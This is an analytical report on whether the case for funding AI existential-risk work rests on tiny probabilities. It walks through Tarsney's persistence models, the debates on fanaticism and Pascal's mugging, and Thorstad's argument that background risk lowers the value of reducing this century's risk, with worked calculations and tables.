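# Whether the long-term value of AI risk work depends on tiny probabilities of persistent impact

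## What is being compared, and where small probabilities enter

AI risk work aims to lower the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on making AI systems do what people intend, tests for dangerous abilities, and work on laws and treaties. Philanthropists and governments fund it with money that could instead go to near-term causes (those whose benefits come mainly within decades), such as malaria nets or better conditions for farmed animals. Since the early 2000s, some philosophers have argued that lowering existential risk should come first because humanity's future may depend on it. Critics reply that the argument relies on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers, and that nobody should donate on that basis.

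Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* opens a series on how to divide charitable money. The options it covers are protecting children from malaria, reducing suffering on factory farms, working on the threats from AI, and splitting the money among them.

### The choice and its units

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney compares a foundation spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on research that lowers existential risk. For the health option, he starts from a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. At that rate, $1 million saves about 333 lives. He values each at 30 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), for a total of about 10,000 QALYs.

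A QALY is one year of life in full health. Many health economists instead use disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or death, so a good programme averts DALYs and adds QALYs.

Other papers use slightly different costs per life saved. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses $4,000 for malaria nets, and *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses $5,000. These figures are several years old, but the differences among them are trivial next to the uncertainties on the other side of the comparison. Farmed animals are a larger omission. Tarsney, Greaves and MacAskill all allow that spending on them might do more good per dollar than spending on human health, but leave it out because comparisons between species are so contentious.

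Nobody can run a trial to find out what the other $1 million buys, so the comparison uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safe programme will certainly save 10 people, while a gamble has a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000 and a 99 percent chance of saving nobody. The gamble's expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, twice that of the safe programme, even though it will almost certainly save nobody.

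The numbers on the AI side are so large because the future could be very long. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had. Tarsney defines longtermism as the thesis that in most choices, or at least most of the important ones, what people ought to do depends mainly on the possible effects on the far future. For him, the far future begins 1,000 years from now; Greaves and MacAskill suggest 100. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century for a million years, 10¹⁴ lives lie ahead. Greaves and MacAskill also cite an estimate of 10⁴⁵ lives for a civilisation of digital minds spread across the Milky Way.

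The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives an example in which spending $1 billion on aligning a superintelligent AI with human interests has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. At $4,000 a life, the same money would save 250,000 people through bed nets, if the price held at that scale. If the catastrophe would kill the roughly 8 billion people alive today, and later people are not counted, the AI spending saves 8 billion ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets would. If 10¹⁴ future lives are counted as well, the AI spending saves about a billion lives in expectation, 4,000 times as many as the nets.

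So the ranking depends on the future lives, which count only if preventing the catastrophe secures them. Persistence is the technical term for how long the difference an action makes will last, compared with what would have happened without it. Tarsney points out that the good state has to last once the world is in it, and that the bad state would have had to last too. A civilisation that survives AI and destroys itself in a nuclear war forty years later has gained forty years. And if another intelligent species would soon have taken humanity's place, extinction would have been a smaller loss than it seemed.

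### Three separate probabilities

People who complain (or concede) that AI risk work rests on tiny probabilities may have any of three chances in mind.

One relevant probability is the chance of an AI catastrophe if nobody does more to prevent it. Estimates vary a great deal, but those who favour the work do not think this chance is tiny. Thorstad notes that many longtermists put existential risk from all sources this century at around fifteen to twenty percent.

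The chance that a given contribution prevents the catastrophe is very small for nearly every donor, mainly because nearly every donor is small. In a deliberately low estimate, Tarsney supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for the next thousand years, could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. That effort would take some 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, which would raise the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

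Tarsney (2023) observes in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that voting has the same structure. Even when a candidate has a substantial chance of either winning or losing, one more supporter's vote raises the probability of winning only very slightly. Tarsney thinks that anyone who distrusts bets on tiny probabilities will also distrust bets on tiny changes in probability, and he may be right about the intuition. Still, small contributions add up, so a million voters can decide an election and a million donors can fund a research field.

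The remaining chance is that preventing the catastrophe makes a difference lasting millions of years. If a million donors pool their money, they may multiply the chance of prevention many times over, but they don't raise the chance of persistence unless their work also makes later centuries safer. The chance of persistence depends on later wars, plagues and technologies, and on whether anything people secure now can survive them. If civilisation is almost certain to end within a few thousand years anyway, then even a society that spends its entire budget on AI risk work is almost certain to gain no more than a few thousand years.

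A philosophical dialogue by Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives each of the three a number. A stranger in a pub tells a man that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, and that the price of one more pint will keep a vaccine laboratory running. The man gives the plague story a probability of one in a billion. If it is true, he thinks there is one chance in a million that the pint makes the difference. He is also 99 percent sure that humanity will go extinct from some other cause before the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected value of the pint is

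10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² × 10¹⁶ = 0.1 lives.

(This is a little low because it leaves out the people who would live between the averted plague and a later extinction.) Saving a tenth of a life is an excellent return for the price of a beer, so he buys the beer.

In the dialogue, the threat and the remedy are both absurd, and the one-in-a-hundred chance of persistence is the man's smallest problem. With AI the pattern may be the reverse. Serious people put the threat at several percent or more, and the remedy is a field of research that a government could fund at scale. Estimates diverge on persistence, and some well-known calculations leave it out. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed, as Thorstad reports, that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The calculation is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸. It has no separate factor for the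 chance that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, survives the full billion years. Thorstad objects that an action has this value only if it changes the risk over the whole billion years, and that people today mostly affect the risk in their own century or the next few.

This is why, for AI risk work, the question of tiny probabilities is mainly about persistence. In the $1 billion example, if 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the AI spending matches the nets once there is about a 1-in-6,000 chance that preventing the catastrophe secures those lives. If 10⁴⁵ lives are at stake, a chance of about 2 in 10³⁵ is enough. Many people would consider a 1-in-6,000 chance a reason to act. But it is hard to see what evidence could persuade anyone that a chance is 2 in 10³⁵ rather than a thousand times smaller, let alone persuade them to forgo saving 250,000 lives for it.

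### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that any sure benefit is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough benefit. More precisely, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that a probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain (Wilkinson 2020, *In Defense of Fanaticism*).

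Anyone who ranks options by expected value and thinks value can grow without limit has to accept this. The gamble is worth ε × V, so it beats the sure thing whenever V is greater than v ÷ ε. If the sure thing is one life and the probability is one in a trillion, the prize must be more than a trillion lives, and a smaller probability requires a larger prize.

Wilkinson gives the example of a donor who can spend $2,000 either on preventing one death from malaria for certain or on speculative research into computing with positronium. This exotic form of matter may be common in the very distant future and might, if the universe has the right structure, keep blissful minds running forever. The research has the higher expected value even if its odds of success are 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but a donor who funds it will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research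 seems intuitively wrong to him, but argues that every way of avoiding that conclusion is worse.

The difficulty arises even without infinite lives, which make the example easy to dismiss. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that a bet on God was worth making for the infinite reward. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to pay it back many times over. Pascal at first has good reason to refuse, because the more money the man offers, the less likely he is to have it. The mugger then claims magical powers that let him deliver any finite amount of happiness. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value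 of 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

A Pascal's mugging is a case in which someone gives up something real because a very unlikely promise or threat has large enough stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and his version shows why Pascal's first defence can fail. A few extra symbols can express a vastly larger number, so on theories that give higher probability to claims that can be stated more briefly, the prize can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

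A person can consistently dislike relying on tiny probabilities and still use expected value for ordinary decisions. A health ministry that chooses vaccines by expected value makes many similar bets at moderate odds, so over the years its results will be close to the average. Somebody who takes bets at one in a quadrillion will almost certainly die without winning any. The ministry also has data, whereas there is little evidence about very remote possibilities. Tarsney declines to assign complete probability distributions to the main quantities in his models because the answer would depend so heavily on guesses about their extremes.

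A consistent fanatic would not necessarily fund AI risk work either. Rethink Priorities points out that the same reasoning could favor spending the money to help insects, which may not be conscious but are extremely numerous, or even microparticles, on the small chance that all matter has a mind. AI risk work would have to compete with each of these, and nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities involved.

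Whether the case for AI risk work rests on tiny probabilities depends on the estimates used. Tarsney suggests that the advantage of existential risk work over public health could rest on a chain of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic inputs he gets 10⁻⁸ or more, and he warns against taking either figure too literally. One proposed reason that AI risk work in particular may not depend on such small probabilities is that advanced AI might fix the course of the future by keeping a set of values or a ruling institution in place for a very long time, which the literature calls lock-in. If so, a difference that people make before lock-in would be likely to persist, and could well last for millions of years.

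This report first covers how to calculate the persistence of an impact and how later risks affect that calculation, then the historical record and the case that AI could make an outcome permanent. Next, it considers whether safety work lowers risk permanently and what would have happened without it. The report then draws on this material to assess how small the probabilities are, which decision rules limit their influence, and how AI risk work ranks against global health and animal welfare, including when only the next few generations count.

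## How expected value depends on how long effects last

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (*Synthese*, 2023), Tarsney examines how much of the case for longtermism survives if people's influence on the future fades with time. There are good reasons to expect this. Expert forecasts of politics and economics are often little better than chance, and they get worse as the horizon lengthens. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead. Societies may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences today become large ones later. If prediction gets worse fast enough with time, people should base their decisions on the near future, however big the far future is.

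He tests this worry using philosophical assumptions that otherwise favor longtermism. He assumes that people can attach precise probabilities to outcomes, that total welfare is what matters, and that the right choice is the one with the highest expected value. But on questions of fact, he mostly picks numbers that are unfavorable to the long-term option.

### Four factors and one rate

The strategies Tarsney examines are all attempts to move the world into a better state and keep it there. Their expected value depends on four factors. Importance is how much better the good state is than the alternative at any given time. Tractability is how much an action can raise the probability of reaching the good state. The other two factors are the persistence of the good state and the persistence of the alternative, which together determine how long the difference lasts.

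Persistence is worth little by itself. Someone who buries a lump of corrosion-resistant metal deep underground can be fairly sure that it will still be there in a million years and that it would not have been there otherwise, but this benefits nobody.

Tarsney concentrates on persistence because doubt about whether changes last for thousands of years counts against existential risk research but not against vitamin A supplements. Someone who doubts that well-meaning outsiders can change the world much should expect less from both, so that doubt doesn't affect the ranking. Doubt about persistence can also remove far more of the research's expected value, because it works like a discount rate and compounds over time.

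In his models, after the first nullifying event, the world is the same as it would have been if the donor had done nothing. A negative nullifying event, such as a later nuclear war, puts the world into the bad state even if the action succeeded. A positive one, such as the rise of another intelligent species, puts the world into the good state even if the action failed.

If these events arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, the probability that none has happened by year t is e^(−λt). If λ is one in a thousand, the difference has a 37 percent chance of lasting at least 1,000 years and a 0.7 percent chance of lasting at least 5,000. On average it lasts 1/λ years, or 1,000 years here.

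Tarsney considers λ both the most important number in his models and the hardest to estimate. He thinks positive events happen at most once in a million years on average, and negative ones at most once in a hundred. He can find no lower limit, because if advanced civilisations are very stable and intelligence rarely evolves, λ could be 10⁻²⁰ or less, which is effectively zero over the lifetime of the stars. He therefore reports results for a wide range of rates and lets readers choose among them.

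### If humanity stays on Earth

Tarsney compares two $1 million grants. One funds a health programme that produces 10,000 QALYs, which he treats as one unit of value. The other raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years by p, which he sets deliberately low, at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. (His example is research on new pathogens, but the arithmetic would be the same for AI.) He counts the second grant's effects only from the end of those thousand years.

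In the simpler of his two models, which he calls the steady state model, humanity never leaves the solar system and produces the same value every year:

expected value = p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = p × v × (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

Here v is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion QALYs, or 600,000 units. T is the latest date at which civilisation could still exist. He uses 500 million years, roughly the earliest point at which the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. Unless λ is extremely small, the term in brackets is close to 1, which leaves

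expected value ≈ p × v ÷ λ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ÷ λ.

The long-term option beats health when this is more than 1, so λ has to be below about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

Multiplying 6 billion years of healthy life by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ gives about one hour, so in expectation the million dollars buys about one extra hour of healthy life for every year that the difference lasts. The health programme buys 10,000 years of healthy life straight away. To match that, the difference has to last about 83 million years on average.

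A civilisation on a single planet would struggle to stay below that threshold. Tarsney points out that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may exceed it, before counting wars and plagues. Even with perfect safety (λ = 0), the risk work would be worth only 6 units by the time the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

These results look very bad for longtermism, but they depend heavily on the guesses for p and v. Tarsney also tries p = 10⁻¹⁰ and supposes that the solar system will one day hold a hundred times as much value as Earth does now. The threshold then rises to 0.006 per year, so the difference needs to last only about 167 years on average, rather than 83 million.

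We can compare the higher p with the values Tarsney derives for $1 million from some published estimates. Those by the biosecurity researchers Millett and Snyder-Beattie imply a p between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Todd, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of 10⁻⁷, five million times Tarsney's own figure. Tarsney advises against taking any of these numbers too seriously, which seems right given how widely they vary.

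### If humanity settles other stars

Tarsney's other model, the cubic growth model, adds a civilisation that spreads outward from Earth at a constant speed:

expected value = p × ∫₀ᵀ (v + w × n(t)) × e^(−λt) dt

The new terms are w, the yearly value produced around an average star, and n(t), the number of stars that people have reached by year t. He sets w at 30,000 units, which corresponds to 300 million people per star with lives about as good as happy lives today. He assumes that settlers leave a thousand years from now and travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He sets T to 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars burn out, though the exact date makes little difference.

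The settled region is a sphere, so the number of stars inside it grows with the cube of time. At Tarsney's density for the Milky Way, 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ stars per cubic light year,

n(t) = (4/3) × π × (0.1 × t)³ × 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × t³.

This holds for the first 1.3 million years, until the settlers are 130,000 light years out and have reached the edge of the galaxy. Beyond that, Tarsney uses a density of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ stars per cubic light year, and growth is far slower.

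As long as most of the value accrues inside the galaxy, the integral is easy to do by hand. The integral of t³ × e^(−λt) over all future time is 6/λ⁴, so the stars contribute

2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 30,000 × 9.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 ÷ λ⁴ ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ ÷ λ⁴.

This equals 1 when λ is about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. On Earth alone the threshold is about one event every 83 million years.

The fourth power explains why small changes in λ matter so much. If the rate falls to a tenth, the difference lasts ten times as long, and the settlers get ten times as far in that time. A sphere with ten times the radius holds a thousand times as many stars. Ten times the duration multiplied by a thousand times the stars gives ten thousand times the value. If humanity stays on Earth, the value increases only tenfold.

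Here are Tarsney's results for rates between one in a hundred and one in a million. Values are in units of 10,000 QALYs, and dates are counted from the end of the first thousand years.

| λ (per year) | Earth only: value | Earth only: 99% accrued by | Settlement: value | Settlement: 99% accrued by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.0000012 | 461 years | 0.00000123 | 542 years |
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 4,605 years | 0.000344 | 9,997 years |
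| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 46,052 years | 3.32 | 100,451 years |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 460,517 years | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 4.6 million years | 47.4 million | 5.6 million years |

The two models agree at the top of the table, because a civilisation that expects a nullifying event within a century has no time to settle anywhere else. In the middle rows, the values in the settlement model increase by a factor of about ten thousand per row. The last increase is smaller because the settlers reach the edge of the galaxy.

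If λ is 10⁻⁵, nearly all the value arrives within about a million years, and the trillions of years that follow add almost nothing. Multiplying by the whole future of the universe therefore overstates the expected value, even when λ is modest. Tarsney suggests that people who accept longtermism should perhaps be longtermists on the scale of thousands or millions of years.

Tarsney finds a λ below 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ plausible but hardly obvious. The threshold corresponds to a risk of about 1.3 percent per century. The longtermists mentioned earlier put existential risk this century at fifteen to twenty percent, which implies an annual rate more than ten times the threshold. If they are right and p is at its lowest, the long-term option has the higher expected value only if risk eventually falls a long way, a hypothesis known as the time of perils. The break-even case is also exotic, because at that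 λ the flow of expected value peaks about 22,000 years in, when by the formula above people have settled around a million stars.

Tarsney admits that his choice of speed is less cautious than his other choices. If he had assumed the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, which is leaving the solar system at less than a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, his two models would give nearly the same answer except at very low values of λ. Delaying the departure by another 500 years, however, barely changes the threshold.

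### What uncertainty does to the result

So far each calculation has used a single value of λ. Nobody knows λ, and averaging the results over its possible values gives a very different answer from using a best guess.

Suppose someone thinks λ is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. The difference would last 1,000 years on average at the higher rate and a million years at the lower one, so its expected duration is about 500,000 years, nearly all of which comes from the possibility of the lower rate. Averaging the two rates first gives about one in two thousand, which would wrongly imply an expected duration of around 2,000 years.

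Tarsney explains in a footnote that uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect as a rate that falls with time. A civilisation that has gone 10,000 years without a nullifying event probably faces a low rate of such events. In the example, if the rate were one in a thousand a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about 1 in 22,000, so people alive at that point could practically rule out that rate.

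To apply this to his comparison, Tarsney asks how little credence a person could give to each favourable possibility without being overconfident. He proposes at least one in a thousand for large-scale space settlement, assuming humanity survives the next thousand years. If settlement happens, he proposes at least

- one in a thousand that λ is 10⁻⁶ or lower,
- one in a hundred that the settlers travel at 80 percent of the speed of light or faster, and
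- one in a million that each star supports the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy lives.

The last of these involves Dyson spheres, structures built around a star to capture its energy, which here would power computers full of simulated minds. All remaining credence goes to pessimistic assumptions, including a λ of one in a thousand. On those assumptions alone, the risk work is worth about 0.00001 units, and the health work is worth more than 80,000 times as much.

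The small credences reverse this result. Settlement combined with a low λ has a probability of 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ and would make the risk work worth 47.4 million units. This possibility adds about 47 units to the work's expected value, which is enough to make it better than health. Settlement with Dyson spheres has a probability of one in a billion and adds about 1,100 units even if λ stays at one in a thousand. Speed makes hardly any difference. With all four credences included, the total is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ units. Elliott Thornley, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, leaves speed out and still finds the risk work more than a hundred billion times better than health.

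An anonymous referee told Tarsney that the probability of Dyson spheres might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, rather than one in a million, and that the probability of the higher speed might be similarly small. Tarsney replied that this was overconfident, since both seem physically feasible and a civilisation might well want the energy, but he conceded that the judgement is partly subjective. His qualitative result doesn't depend on it, because the 47 units remain even without Dyson spheres and fast ships. To eliminate those, a sceptic has to put the joint probability of settlement and a λ of 10⁻⁶ or lower at less than about one in 47 million.

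Tarsney warns that the same mechanism applies to moral theories. If people also maximise expected value when they are unsure which ethical view is correct, then a theory that adds up everyone's welfare can outweigh every other view they hold, even if they give it only a small credence. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should handle moral uncertainty this way.

### How much rests on the tails

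A very small chance can now decide the ranking, and Tarsney proposes a way to measure how small. He orders each option's possible outcomes from worst to best, removes the worst outcomes up to some probability μ and the best outcomes up to the same probability, and recalculates the expected values from the rest. The smallest μ that changes which option ranks first is μ*, and the score is 1 − 2μ*. A score very close to 1 means that the ranking depends on outcomes in the extreme tails.

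For example, the report began with a choice between a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000 people and saving 10 for certain. Removing the best 0.5 percent of the gamble's outcomes roughly halves the chance of winning, so its expected value falls from 20 lives to about 10, which matches the certain option. So μ* is about 0.005 and the score is about 0.99.

Tarsney's two figures for the choice between health and existential risk, mentioned earlier, come from different inputs. The joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less is for someone who accepts his low p and also finds settlement, Dyson spheres, high speeds and a low λ improbable. The figure of 10⁻⁸ or more is for someone who puts p at 10⁻⁷ and thinks each of the four assumptions more likely than not. (Four independent coin flips all land heads one time in sixteen, and a sixteenth of 10⁻⁷ is about 6 × 10⁻⁹.)

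Both figures include p. Dividing each by p gives the chance that the world turns out as the argument requires, given that the money makes the difference. This chance is 10⁻¹⁸ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁴), or about 1 in 20,000, on the pessimistic reading and about 1 in 10 on the optimistic one. So 10⁻¹⁸ is tiny mostly because the donation is small. A chance of 1 in 20,000 is still small, but people do pay to guard against risks of that size.

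The measure can mislead when two options are nearly tied, because trimming almost anything will reverse their order and put the score close to 1, even if no outcome is extreme. Tarsney offers it only as a rough guide, and says it is unclear whether a high score should worry anyone or where the cut-off would be. Choices like this one are borderline under his preferred rule for handling small probabilities.

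### Objections and replies

In 2022 Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry wrote a long critique of a working version of the paper for a programme that trains people to find flaws in influential arguments. It includes a dialogue between Larry, a longtermist, and Sandy, a sceptic. When Sandy learns that nullifying events begin only after the first thousand years, she is amazed that Larry wants her to accept that effects persist for that long before they start discussing persistence.

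She has a point, although Tarsney's model does include the thousand years she says are missing. He defines p as the change in the probability that humanity survives those years, so the risk of disasters during that time should already lower p. But he estimates p from working hours and never models those disasters.

It is easy to drop the thousand-year delay from the Earth-only model and count value from today. If p is the reduction in extinction risk this century, the value is still about p × v ÷ λ. With Todd's p of 10⁻⁷ and a λ of one in a hundred, the highest rate Tarsney considers plausible, this comes to 10⁻⁷ × 600,000 ÷ 0.01 = 6 units. The risk work is then worth six times as much as the health work, even though its effect lasts only a century on average. With Tarsney's p, it is worth about a millionth of a unit. So the thousand-year delay matters much less than the disagreement about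 p, and anyone who trusts an estimate like Todd's can favor the risk work without assuming a future of millions of years.

Sandy also complains that she asked how anyone could know what their actions will do in a thousand years, and Larry instead told her how often the world resets. Tarsney replies that his probabilities describe what people have reason to believe, so p and λ should reflect their ignorance. For extinction, prediction is also less of a problem than it sounds. Friedman and colleagues suggest that forecasts of complex events may be useless beyond about ten years, but Sandy agrees that humanity has to survive the next ten years to survive the next thousand. We can know that people who die out in 2040 will have no descendants in the year 3000 without predicting that year's politics.

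Prediction does matter for the sign of p. A grant can backfire, such as by drawing attention to a dangerous technology, and Tarsney acknowledges that p can be negative because it is a difference between two probabilities. He presents 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ as very conservative, and it probably is as an estimate of p's size. But suppose a grant could shift the probability of survival by 10⁻⁷ in either direction. For a net gain of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the chance of helping must then exceed the chance of harming by one in five million. If the donor is wrong about which is more likely, the expected value is negative, and a longer future makes the loss larger.

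Friedman and colleagues find a similar gap in the treatment of uncertainty. Tarsney gives some weight in his minimum credences to a galaxy full of happy simulated minds but none to a galaxy full of suffering ones. In a footnote, he assumes that the average value of all the less spectacular outcomes is not negative. On his numbers, a miserable Dyson-sphere civilisation would be about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as bad as an ordinary settled galaxy is good, so it could cancel the ordinary case's expected value even if it were a quadrillion times less likely. The critics still expect the good extremes to outweigh the bad ones and don't think the gap changes Tarsney's conclusion, but they want him to argue for his assumption.

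Tarsney raises a related doubt. Large civilisations might last for a very long time while drifting between good and bad institutions or values, in which case the average value of keeping one going could be close to zero. He thinks this is improbable because the good and bad periods would have to cancel out almost exactly. That is a reason to expect the average not to be close to zero, but on its own it does not show that the average is positive.

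Others criticize the constant rate as too pessimistic. One commenter in the forum discussion of Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, which also uses constant risk, finds it strange that the risk would stay the same as humanity grows, since 10²⁰ people ought to be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. A constant risk also guarantees eventual extinction. Another commenter, in the discussion of *Extinction risk and longtermism*, considers exponential decay at a fixed rate a poor way to estimate long-term survival.

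Tarsney chose a constant rate partly because it is simple and partly because it is unfavourable to longtermism. He doubts that spreading out would protect people from everything, because it helps most against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are arguably minor dangers next to hostile AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. A century ago hardly anyone could have imagined the existential risks that worry people most today, and later technologies may bring new ones. His treatment of uncertainty also partly answers the objection, since an unknown rate acts like a falling one. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends a different model, by Ord, Thorstad and Adamczewski, to include variable persistence, more complicated patterns of risk and further ways for value to grow.

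Effects can also fade without any dramatic event. Friedman and colleagues imagine that Larry teaches a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises. The leaders retire, their successors never take the course, and eventually nothing remains of his work. They argue that Tarsney's way of estimating λ leaves this out. If the effects fade at a steady rate f, we can account for it by adding f to λ, so the difference shrinks as e^(−(λ + f)t). With λ at 10⁻⁶ and lessons that last fifty years, f is 0.02 and λ is negligible by comparison. But if the lessons prevent a war that would have killed everyone, the survivors don't go extinct when the lessons are forgotten. Fading then limits how many wars the work can prevent, which affects p, while how long survival lasts is a separate question.

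The same distinction matters for AI. Tarsney expects λ to be much higher for efforts to reform institutions or change values than for efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or would have adopted it anyway. Much AI governance work aims at reform. But if a reform prevents extinction, the lower rate applies to that outcome, even if the reform is later undone.

Friedman and colleagues think AI risk work may do better in the model than Tarsney's example suggests. Many forecasters expect human-level AI this century, so a thousand years of all-out effort would probably raise the chance of survival by more than the one percentage point on which Tarsney bases p. Some AI failures could leave the world in a bad state for a very long time, and a civilisation that gets advanced AI right might suffer fewer extinction events later. The benefits may also come in degrees,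 with slightly safer systems making the future slightly better. If so, the value of the work would not depend on one improbable success.

If they are right about later extinctions, the model needs to change. Tarsney assumes that the choice between the two grants has no effect on nullifying events, but successful AI work would make some of them rarer. His definition of the good state also fits AI risk poorly. It requires only that some intelligent civilisation exists in the part of the universe reachable from Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy might count as one.

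## What later risk does to the value of surviving this century

Tarsney varies the rate of later disasters but holds fixed how much a grant changes the probability of survival. The philosopher Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski instead ask how much it is worth to remove a given share of this century's risk if later centuries are dangerous too. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses their model to argue that people who think existential risk is high should generally put less value on reducing it.

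### The simple model

In the model, every century that humanity survives produces the same value, v. Every century also carries the same probability h of an existential catastrophe. All catastrophes are extinctions, so nothing of value comes afterwards. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − h)^i, and the expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + (1 − h)³ + …] = v × (1 − h) ÷ h.

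If h is 20 percent, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of value. If h is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risk as it was (a one-period reduction). The chance of getting through this century rises by f × h. Getting through is worth v for the century itself and v × (1 − h) ÷ h for everything after it, which together make v ÷ h. So the action is worth

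f × h × (v ÷ h) = f × v.

The value of removing a tenth of this century's risk does not depend on the level of risk, h. A higher h means there is more risk to remove but makes survival less valuable, and the two effects cancel exactly. If h is 20 percent, the action adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5v, so the action is worth 0.1v. If h is 2 percent, it adds only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the action is again worth 0.1v.

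Even an action that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one century. Thorstad points out that removing a trillionth of the risk would then be worth a trillionth of v, and that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Even one century of human life is worth 600 billion QALYs (v) on Tarsney's figure of 6 billion a year. A $1 million grant therefore matches the 10,000 QALYs of his health programme if it removes one sixty-millionth of this century's risk. If that risk is 20 percent and Todd is right that $100 billion would lower it by one percentage point, the grant removes one two-millionth of the risk and is worth thirty times as much as the health programme. With Tarsney's much lower p, the grant is worth less than a hundred-thousandth as much as the health programme. At this level of risk, the ranking depends on how much risk the money can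 remove and hardly at all on what happens millions of years from now.

Perhaps it is unfair to compare equal fractions, since halving a 20 percent risk may be much harder than halving a 2 percent risk. But if people compare equal numbers of percentage points, pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it more. Cutting risk by one point is worth 0.01 × v ÷ h, which is 0.05v when risk starts at 20 percent and 0.5v when it starts at 2 percent. Thorstad allows that risk may be harder to reduce when it is lower. Muñoz Morán prefers equal fractions because they build in diminishing returns, with each further halving removing fewer points than the one before.

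AI risk work addresses only one of several dangers, and the others limit its value. If an action removes a fraction f of one danger, and that danger makes up b of the total risk h, the action is worth f × v × (b ÷ h). If AI accounted for 10 of the 20 percentage points of total risk, removing a tenth of the AI risk would be worth 0.05v. Thorstad applies this to a $250 billion biosecurity programme that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate would cut the risk from pathogens by 1 percent. Their most favourable figure is 12.5 cents per year of life saved. If total risk is 20 percent per century and the programme lowers risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, well above the $100 or so that he uses as a benchmark for global health. The cost is 2,000 times higher because Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 10,000 centuries of future life, whereas at 20 percent risk per century humanity can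 expect only five, including the one it has just survived.

### Growing value and permanent cuts

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, because they may contain more people with better lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a one-period reduction is worth f × v ÷ h. With quadratic growth, the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first and the reduction is worth f × v × (2 − h) ÷ h². Cubic growth, which would roughly describe settlers spreading outward through space, gives f × v × (h² − 6h + 6) ÷ h³. These are the results for removing a tenth of this century's risk:

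| Value of later centuries | h = 20% | h = 2% | h = 0.2% | h = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic growth | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but it raises the figures for low risk far more. Under cubic growth, the action is worth about a billion times more if risk is 0.02 percent per century than if it is 20 percent. Thorstad adds that the cubic figures assume expansion begins immediately, and that any delay lowers them.

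With exponential growth, the sum can become infinite. If the risk is 20 percent per century, this happens once value grows by 25 percent per century, or about 0.22 percent a year. Thorstad doesn't think anyone should expect such growth to continue forever. He calculates that if income per person kept growing at 2.1 percent a year, it would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries.

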